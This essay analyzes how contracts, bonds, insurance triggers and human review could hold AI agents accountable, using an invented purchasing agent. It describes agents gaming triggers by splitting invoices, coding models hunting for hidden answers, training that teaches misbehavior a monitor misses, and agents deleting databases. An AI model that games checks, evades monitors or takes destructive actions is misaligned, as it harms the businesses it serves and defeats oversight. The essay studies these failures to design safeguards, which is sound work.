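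The same thing can happen to a trigger. Suppose a company's old log contains 10,000 payments, of which 100 were oversized and unapproved and another 100 were halves of invoices split to avoid approval. Assume all 200 are equally bad. The trigger fires only on the first 100, so its correlation with bad payments is about 0.70, which looks fairly strong. The company then introduces the bond, and the oversized payments stop.

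| | Old log | Agent asks for approval | Agent splits instead | Agent splits even more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized, unapproved payments | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split payments | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Proper payments | 9,800 | 9,900 | 9,800 | 9,700 |
| Times the trigger fires | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad payments | 200 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The trigger is silent in all three new logs, though the agent has improved in only one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that can help to tell them apart:

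improvement in the goal ≥ (1/r) × (improvement in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the new mix of behavior departs from the old one. In the example, the bound guarantees at least 58 fewer bad payments if the agent asks for approval, and the true figure is 100. If the agent instead splits every oversized payment, the guarantee falls to exactly zero, which is also the true improvement. With even more splitting, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. It also gives no guarantee if the agent does something that never appears in the old log, such as paying through a new kind of account.

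Laidlaw and colleagues used this result to train systems with a penalty for departing from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy scored −2.28 on the true measure of commuting time, where higher is better. Training on speed alone lowered the score to −57.38. Adding the best version of the penalty raised it to −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true goal.

A contract could include a similar safeguard. The company could record the distribution of its payment sizes before the bond began, and an auditor could investigate any large change, such as a tripling of payments between $5,000 and $10,000. This check is needed because the correlation in the old log is good evidence only while the agent's behavior roughly matches that log.

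### How large the penalty must be

Raising the penalty seems an obvious way to stop gaming, but it may only change which kind of misbehavior pays best. Suppose the purchasing agent takes whichever course has the highest expected score. Honest work scores 5, because waiting for approval slows the task down. One oversized payment without approval scores 10, and two split payments score 9. The trigger sometimes fires on honest work, when an approval goes missing, and it catches a few of the splits. (All of these numbers are invented.)

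| Course of action | Chance that the trigger fires | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 20 | Score with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5% | 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| One oversized payment | 90% | 10 | −8 | −80 |
| Two split payments | 5% | 9 | 8 | 4 |

A penalty of about 5.6 is enough to make honest work better than an oversized payment. Somebody who had thought only of oversized payments might therefore consider 20 a generous margin. But at 20 the best course is to split. Honest work scores highest only if the penalty exceeds this amount:

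(score from gaming − score from honest work) / (chance of detection − chance of a false alarm)

For splitting, that is (9 − 5) / (0.05 − 0.005), or about 89.

Better detection can replace a larger penalty. With the penalty at 20, the trigger would have to catch 20.5% of splits instead of 5%. Treating all payments to one firm within 30 days as a single payment might easily reach that rate.

If the trigger is no more likely to fire on split payments than on honest work, no penalty is large enough to deter splitting, because raising the penalty lowers the honest agent's average score at least as much as the dishonest agent's. Penalties can also fail when the trigger is slightly more likely to fire on split payments. If it caught 0.9% of splits, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. False alarms alone would then cancel honest work's entire score of 5, so the agent would do at least as well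 by buying nothing.

### Where the likeness fails

Training applies a reward function to a very large number of attempts, while a trigger may matter only a few times a year. Suppose an agent happens to exploit a gap in the wording once in every 100,000 attempts. In 10 million training attempts, this would happen about 100 times, and training could reinforce the behavior each time. A purchasing agent that makes 1,000 payments a year would have about a 1% chance of exploiting the gap in a given year. Wording that would fail quickly as a reward might therefore last for years in a contract.

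This assumes that the agent finds gaps only by accident, which may be too optimistic. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult problems in a sealed environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. If so, an agent can already have the habit of looking for ways around rules when it is deployed. *SpecBench* also found that measured and real scores moved further apart as agents took more steps on a task, so a long task can produce some of the same pressure as training.

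A financial penalty also falls on a company and doesn't directly change the model. The penalty in the calculation above lowered the agent's own score, but a forfeited $100,000 bond changes the agent only if the supplier responds, for example by blocking split payments or switching to a better model. However, the supplier's managers can read the contract and fix the agent before anything goes wrong, whereas a training penalty has no effect until the model does something that incurs it.

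The supplier's gains from misbehavior may also differ from the agent's. An agent that skips approvals finishes its tasks sooner, but the supplier benefits only if speed helps it sell the product. So a $100,000 penalty might be enough for a supplier whose customers care more about control than speed, but too small for one that competes on speed.

In training, only the model gains from exploiting the reward, and it gains only higher scores. A bond gives people on both sides a financial stake. The company may be tempted to provoke violations so that it can collect, but it also has a reason to look for split payments that the trigger missed. Few people have a comparable reason to check the scores in somebody else's training run.

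Lastly, a contract can pair the trigger with later judgement. Nobody can review millions of training scores, but an auditor can review the few payments that led to a claim and apply the kind of implied term that protected the vase. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) shows that when objective measures become more accurate, it is sometimes best to give judgement more weight, because the relationship is then worth more and the firm has less reason to break its promises. An auditor who can rely on the log for large payments might similarly have more time to look for patterns among small ones.

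### If trigger results enter training

A supplier that has just lost its bond may want to retrain the agent, and would naturally use the runs that set off the trigger. The trigger would then be part of a reward function. Training would apply it to many attempts and change the model directly, with no auditor reviewing each result, so most of the differences between a trigger and a reward would disappear.

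Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that penalizing a model for what a monitor detects can teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. In the penalty example, if training with a penalty of 20 moved the agent from oversized payments to split ones, the bond's trigger would fire on 5% of its misbehavior instead of 90%. Alarms would fall by 94% with no reduction in misbehavior, and the supplier could in good faith present the drop as evidence of improvement.

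The contract could therefore require the supplier to keep the bond's trigger results out of training and to report any retraining. The auditor could also run a separate check, such as a review of randomly chosen invoices, and never give the supplier the results in a form it could train on. After each retraining, the auditor would remeasure how often the trigger catches each known kind of misbehavior. The supplier could still fix a fault that the trigger revealed without changing the model, for example by making the payment system refuse unapproved payments.

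## What should follow automatically, and what should wait for human judgement?

If a payment system refuses a large payment because it finds no approval, a mistake does little harm, since the manager can approve the payment an hour later. Taking $100,000 from the agent's supplier is much harder to undo. Proposed contracts for AI differ in how much they allow to happen before anyone examines the facts, and in who examines them.

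### Bonds for AI catastrophes

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), Daniel Reti proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. An AI developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, and a separate company would hold the investors' money. If a disaster specified in the bond occurred, that money would pay for the damage. Ordinary insurers have no long record of AI disasters to price from, and a single disaster could exceed what any one of them can pay. The coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent safety rating, so a careless developer would pay more every year, even without a disaster.

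Reti compares three triggers.

| Trigger | What fires it | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A court awards damages | Likely to be accurate | Victims and investors wait for the court |
| Parametric | A measured event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may not be a sign of catastrophe |
| Industry loss | Total AI losses across all developers pass a set amount | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | Developers share the cost of each other's failures, which weakens the incentive to be careful |

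He suggests combining the first two. If a monitor detected a specified technical failure, the money would go into escrow, where a third party would hold it until a court confirmed liability. This protects investors against a false alarm. It does less for victims, because they still wait for the court and the investors' money was already in safekeeping. The escrow mainly stops the money from going back to investors if the bond matures during the lawsuit. Investors would charge for that. If $400 million stayed frozen for three years and could have earned four percentage points more a year elsewhere, they would lose $48 million.

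The bonds would be expensive in any case. Reti estimates that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want a coupon of 10–14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. The ratio for Jamaica's hurricane bond was about 4.7. By Clarke's test for index insurance, a developer should consider the bond only if it would pay, on average, more than 10–14% of its value in years of serious loss. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage, at least 200 times that cover.

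In a related design, the AI risk bond, each developer writes its own trigger instead of using a standard one. Auditors rate the wording, and investors demand a higher return if they find it weak. The strongest argument for this approach is that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might go wrong, so an official list would soon be out of date. Developers know their systems best, and writing a trigger forces them to state their own view of the risks.

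Investors would probably penalize vague wording, which might cause them unexpected losses. But they have little reason to penalize a trigger for being too narrow. They lose their money when the trigger fires, so a bond that pays out after 10,000 deaths is safer for them than one that pays out after ten, and they would accept a lower return on it. Future victims would prefer the broader trigger, but they have no part in the sale. A regulator could set a minimum, but would then have to define the trigger itself.

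Both designs depend on someone finding a good trigger. Leung and colleagues concluded that catastrophe bonds had not formed to cover the failure of an AI model shared by many companies because there was no accepted parametric trigger. Outsiders can see when a provider has an outage or goes back to an older version of its model, but neither event may match what policyholders lost. A faulty model update also has no obvious measure of severity, such as air pressure for a hurricane. It might make thousands of purchasing agents slightly worse at arithmetic while the provider's status page showed everything running normally.

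Leung and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to be among the last arrangements to appear for this risk, followed only by a government backstop. Trout and colleagues want trade bodies to publish standard wording for AI definitions, exclusions and triggers. Standard wording would reduce arguments about what a contract means, but it can't make a poor index track the losses.

### Why a cloud outage is easier to specify

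In August 2026, the insurer AIG launched parametric cover for cloud outages, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). The payout follows a preset formula that accounts for the length of the outage and its potential financial impact. Cover starts after a two-hour waiting period. AIG developed the product with Parametrix, which specializes in insuring digital infrastructure, and offers it to US customers as an addition to their cyber policies.

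An outage is easier to specify than misbehavior because an outside firm can detect it by sending requests to the service and timing the answers. The firm doesn't need to read the customer's files or know what the customer was trying to do. A large outage also affects many customers at once, so an insurer can check one customer's report against the others. And the customer who would collect the money usually can't shut down the provider's data center.

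None of this is true of the purchasing agent. When it pays an unapproved invoice, an outside test would find it working normally. Whether the payment was wrong depends on instructions and approvals that only the company and its supplier can see, and both have money at stake.

Even an outage can be hard to define, because a service may be very slow or fail in only one region. The contract therefore has to define "down", perhaps as answering fewer than half of all requests within ten seconds. Basis risk also remains, since a shop whose website fails for 110 minutes on its busiest day gets nothing from a policy with a two-hour waiting period.

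The purchasing agent's supplier could offer similar cover for hours when the agent doesn't respond. The cover would compensate the company for missed purchases, but not for purchases the agent shouldn't have made.

### Stakes for individual agents

For misbehavior by a single agent, *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes a market in which an insurer stakes money that it loses if the agent misbehaves. The agent's operator pays a premium and may leave a smaller deposit of its own. In return for taking on the risk, the insurer can inspect the agent's private records. Insurers could specialize in the risks they understand, so one might test whether attackers can manipulate the language model while another checks limits on payments.

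A dispute goes through up to four steps:

1. The user files a claim with evidence and a small bond.
2. The insurer pays or refuses.
3. If the insurer refuses, the user can escalate by posting a larger bond, which the insurer must match.
4. A verifier decides, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

This design's strength is that the verifier should rarely have to act, because an insurer that expects to lose will pay at once and a user with a false claim won't risk the bond. Hu and Chen prove that honest behavior is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by departing from it alone, if three conditions hold. The insurer's stake must cover the loss. The agent's deposit and future business must be worth more than it could gain by misbehaving. And users must find it worthwhile to pursue valid claims, which the paper writes as 2L + B > F, where L is the loss, B the bond and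 F the verifier's fee. This counts the recovered loss as a profit. Subtracting the user's original loss gives the stricter condition L + B > F.

The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, the bond is $5,000 and the fee is $2,000. A user with a false claim gains $105,000 if the verifier wrongly upholds it and loses $7,000 otherwise. False claims are then profitable, on average, if the verifier upholds more than 6.25% of them. A $50,000 bond would raise that threshold to about 26%, but a small customer with a valid claim might not have $50,000 to post. Hu and Chen list the definition of misbehavior among the unsolved problems.

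### Escrow and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which treats each task as a job with a signed agreement. The agreement states what the agent must do, how an evaluator will judge the result, and when claims are due. For a task such as making slides, the user can lose only the fee, so the fee stays in escrow until the evaluator accepts the work. If the agent needs the user's money to do the job, escrow isn't enough, because the money may be gone before anyone can check the result. In that case, the user can buy protection from an underwriter, which may require the agent's provider to post collateral.

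In the paper's example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the underwriter charges a premium of $0.20, and the provider posts $1 as collateral. After the exchange, the provider submits the bank's receipt, and the evaluator compares it with the agreement. If the agent has failed, Andy gets his fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to a limit. If the provider had refused to post collateral, Andy could have gone ahead without protection, but only by signing a statement that he accepted the risk.

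A simulation tested the arrangement on 5,000 jobs that needed users' money, with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter charged the following premium:

premium = estimated chance of failure × money not covered by collateral × (1 + λ)

Here λ is the margin for costs and profit. Suppose a job involves $1,000 and has a 15% chance of failure, and collateral covers half the loss. The premium is $75 with no margin and $150 with a margin of 100%. The user's expected loss without protection is $150, so a user who isn't especially worried about risk would buy at $75 but not at $150.

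| Margin (λ) | Share of users who chose protection | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% | Above zero |

The reductions look better than they are, because the simulation doesn't count premiums as losses. The underwriter does need a margin to survive bad years, but the negative balance that the paper takes as proof could easily be bad luck. A premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average, and the shortfall is small for 5,000 jobs.

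The results are more informative about bad estimates. When the underwriter recognized no risk, it gave protection away. The share of users who chose protection rose to 82%, and the underwriter lost 67,483, so a popular scheme can be close to collapse. Collateral helped by keeping some risky jobs from going ahead. With accurate estimates, failures fell by 12–23% whatever the margin.

The simulation's evaluator sees the true outcome of every job, so it never has to settle a dispute. This access is realistic for a currency exchange with a bank receipt, but not for judging whether a report was good. The paper leaves open which failures should lead to automatic settlement and which need human adjudication or a court.

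| Contract | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bond, combined version | A technical failure, followed by a finding of liability | A monitor, then a court | The money freezes, then goes to victims |
| AI risk bond | Any event the developer specifies | Whoever the bond's terms name | Investors' money compensates victims |
| Insured Agents | Misbehavior that the policy covers | The insurer, then a verifier if the user objects | The insurer's stake pays the user |
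| Agentic Risk Standard | Failure to meet the signed agreement | An evaluator | A refund of the fee, and a claim on the underwriter |
| AIG's cloud-outage cover | An outage longer than two hours | A formula applied to the downtime | A payout set by the formula |

### What an outsider can establish

Blockchains are ledgers that many computers maintain together, and their designers have had to decide which faults software can punish without a judge. In many blockchains, the computers' owners deposit a stake and lose it if they break certain rules. One rule forbids signing two conflicting versions of the same entry. The two signatures prove the fault, so software can take the stake automatically.

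Other faults leave no such proof on the ledger. The Eigen Foundation, which supports a blockchain project called EigenLayer, calls a fault "intersubjective" if software can't identify it from the ledger but all reasonable observers would recognize it. The crypto news site ChainCatcher gives the examples of a false report of an asset's price and an AI program that isn't working correctly. EigenLayer planned to penalize these faults by splitting its token into two versions and letting people choose which one to accept. CoinDesk's *The Protocol* reported in May 2024 that the mechanism was unfinished. An ordinary panel of arbitrators can serve the same purpose, and would be a less cumbersome way to settle a dispute over an invoice.

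For some faults, no outsider can also tell who was responsible. Suppose a furniture maker seems to know the most the company will pay. The purchasing agent or an employee may have revealed the figure, and the furniture maker won't say who did.

These distinctions suggest different consequences. If the log proves a violation, the penalty can follow with little or no review. If informed people would agree about a violation that the log can't prove, a panel should decide before anyone pays. If nobody can attribute the fault, no penalty is fair, and the company has to rely on prevention, perhaps by withholding its maximum price from the agent. Insurance could still compensate the company for overpaying, because that doesn't require identifying who was at fault.

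It is hard to know in advance whether reasonable people will agree. Informed readers disagreed about whether the attack on Hugging Face met California's definition, so the parties should measure how well reviewers agree on past cases before relying on a panel.

### Writing the rule first or leaving it to a judge

Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable" speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what it meant in a particular case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, starting with the people who have to decide how to act.

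Rules suit events that happen often. In an invented example, a precise rule about split invoices costs $20,000 to write and $10 to apply to each case, while a clause against "evading the approval limit" costs $1,000 to write and $2,000 of an arbitrator's time per case. By the tenth case, the rule is cheaper overall. An agent that makes thousands of payments a year could easily produce ten doubtful cases, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. On cost alone, a court is a sensible choice for a bond that covers AI catastrophes. Hurricane bonds can use a rule because the weather service already measures every storm.

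Rules also produce false alarms and miss events. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A company that finds its $10,000 rule too crude can write a more detailed rule, such as the 30-day total that catches split invoices, instead of handing the matter to an arbitrator.

The legal scholars Robert Scott and George Triantis applied similar reasoning to private contracts in 2006. Parties who write a vague term such as "best efforts" spend less on drafting and let a court decide later, knowing what happened, which facts are relevant. But they pay for litigation if they end up in court. A trial may well be worth its cost in a dispute over a $400 million bond, but rarely in one over a $12,000 invoice.

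Since 2009, industry committees have ruled on defaults for credit default swaps, an approach that falls between applying a formula and going to court. In the original design, dealers had ten votes on a committee and investment firms had five. A decision needed 12 of the 15, so neither group could decide alone. If the committee couldn't reach 12 votes, the question went to outside reviewers.

The committee's ruling applies to every standard contract on the company, so the parties don't get different answers from different courts. A similar committee might work for AI agents, because one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of bonds. If a ruling cost $50,000 and settled 1,000 disputes, the cost would be $50 per dispute. But a wrong ruling would settle all 1,000 disputes wrongly, and committee members might hold the contracts they were voting on.

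### Acting in two steps

One way to divide the work is by how much harm a mistake would do. The system would automatically take steps that do little harm and can be reversed, such as holding a payment or freezing a deposit. A person would decide on any step that is more harmful or can't be reversed, such as forfeiting the deposit.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose interrupting an agent when doing so would prevent more loss, on average, than it costs. Their system scores each action partly by how hard it would be to undo, and an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero. On records of 1,000 runs by coding agents, this test reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

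The losses in that experiment were estimates. No insurer had published claims for such agents, so the researchers wrote rules that convert an agent's actions into dollars. Experts who audited 300 of the results left 295 unchanged. The score also predicts only moderately well which runs will fail. Given one failed run and one successful run, the failed one had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes the score useful for choosing which actions a person should check, but far too weak for deciding who loses a bond.

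The earlier example of a million runs shows how much the choice of automatic step matters. The monitor raised about 5,090 alarms, of which 90 were true. Suppose each bad run would cost $10,000 if nobody stopped it, and a reviewer always recognizes a bad run.

| Automatic step | Cost of each alarm | Total cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment until a person checks it | $50 | $254,500 | $900,000 |
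| Suspend the agent for a day | $2,000 | $10.2 million | $900,000 |

An automatic step is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $177 per alarm. Holding the payment is clearly worthwhile, but suspending the agent costs 11 times as much as it saves.

Human review doesn't eliminate the problem of false alarms either. Suppose the reviewer also decides on forfeits, and confirms 90% of the true alarms but also 2% of the false ones. That produces 100 undeserved forfeits and 81 deserved ones, so most forfeits would take money unfairly even though the reviewer clears 98% of the false alarms. If the reviewer confirmed only 0.2% of the false alarms, about one forfeit in nine would be undeserved.

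The second step is therefore most useful when it brings in new evidence. For example, if a missing approval set off the alarm, a reviewer who calls the manager may learn that the approval was given but nobody recorded it, which rereading the log would not show.

### The purchasing agent in two steps

For the purchasing agent, the parties could agree on the following responses.

| What happens | Automatic step | What waits, and for whom |
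|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a $12,000 payment with no approval | The payment system holds the payment | The manager approves or refuses it |
| A $12,000 payment has already gone out with no approval on record | The agent loses its power to make payments, and the supplier's $100,000 freezes | The supplier has five working days to produce an approval before it forfeits the money |
| The agent requests a second $6,000 payment to the same firm within a week | The payment system holds the second payment | An auditor decides whether the two were really one purchase |
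| The first invoice in yen arrives | The payment system holds that invoice | The company decides whether the agent may handle yen, and the supplier forfeits nothing |
| A furniture maker seems to know the company's maximum price | None | The company investigates, and the supplier forfeits nothing |

In the second row, the forfeit goes ahead unless the supplier objects. This is close to Hu and Chen's design, in which the verifier works only when someone contests a claim. This arrangement suits a violation that can be proved from the log, because most suppliers will have no defence, and those whose approval went missing can produce a copy. Freezing the money also costs the supplier little, about $100 for a week's delay on $100,000 at 5% interest.

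The agent in that row can still prepare orders for a person to send. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that insurers ask what an agent has authority to change and what approvals it needs first. The same model carries much less risk as a drafting tool than inside a payment system. Removing one permission can therefore remove most of the danger while the company keeps some of the benefit.

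The third row needs judgement, because two payments of $6,000 might be two ordinary orders. The contract could remove the need for judgement by automatically treating them as one payment. That would catch every simple split, but a company that buys paper every Monday would need approval for a routine order. The parties could start by letting the auditor decide, and write a rule once they had seen enough cases to know what it should cover.

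### The case against waiting

A second step can remove the speed that is the main attraction of parametric contracts. A company that has lost a large sum may need money this week, before an investigation can finish. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This is a sensible way to learn what went wrong, but it takes time. A contract could pay a fifth of the money at once and the rest after the decision. If the claim then failed, the company would have to return the advance, which a company in trouble might already have spent.

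Giving someone the final decision also gives others a reason to influence them. An auditor who depends on the supplier for future work may be slow to find against it, a risk that doesn't arise when a formula compares an amount with a limit. The AI risk bond proposal includes useful safeguards, such as assigning auditors in rotation from an approved pool and banning them from consulting for the companies they audit. The bond's terms could also require the auditor to publish reasons for every decision. These measures reduce the problem, but whoever chooses the pool could still be influenced.

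Leniency can weaken the incentive to behave well, even if whoever decides is honest. If an auditor excuses half of all real violations out of sympathy, the chance of a penalty falls by half, and the penalty has to rise to compensate.

An automatic suspension can itself do harm. It can be lifted after a day, but if the agent was about to order a part that a factory needed, the factory can't recover the lost day. Automatic suspensions are also easy to abuse. If the agent stopped whenever an invoice arrived in an unfamiliar currency, anyone with the company's email address could stop it. Holding only the suspicious invoice avoids this. If a claimant can freeze a supplier's money by making an accusation, the contract should require the claimant to post a bond too.

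Reviewers may also stop reviewing carefully. In the million-run example, they would see about 55 false alarms for every true one, and might well start approving everything. The auditor could test for this by adding known violations to the queue. If reviewers missed many of them, the company would need a stricter threshold or more reviewers.

In some cases, any response after the action comes too late. Xu and colleagues cite coding agents that deleted companies' working databases with single commands. Freezing a bond afterwards may help pay for the damage, but it doesn't bring back the data. For such actions, the software has to block the command automatically until a person allows it.

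Finally, the contract has to state what happens if nobody decides. If the frozen money automatically goes to one side after 30 days, that side gains by dragging out the review. The parties could instead require whoever holds the missing evidence to act. For an unapproved payment, that is the supplier, provided it receives a copy of every approval, so it should lose the bond if it doesn't respond. For a suspected split, the company knows what it ordered and why, so the supplier should get its money back unless the company makes its case in time.
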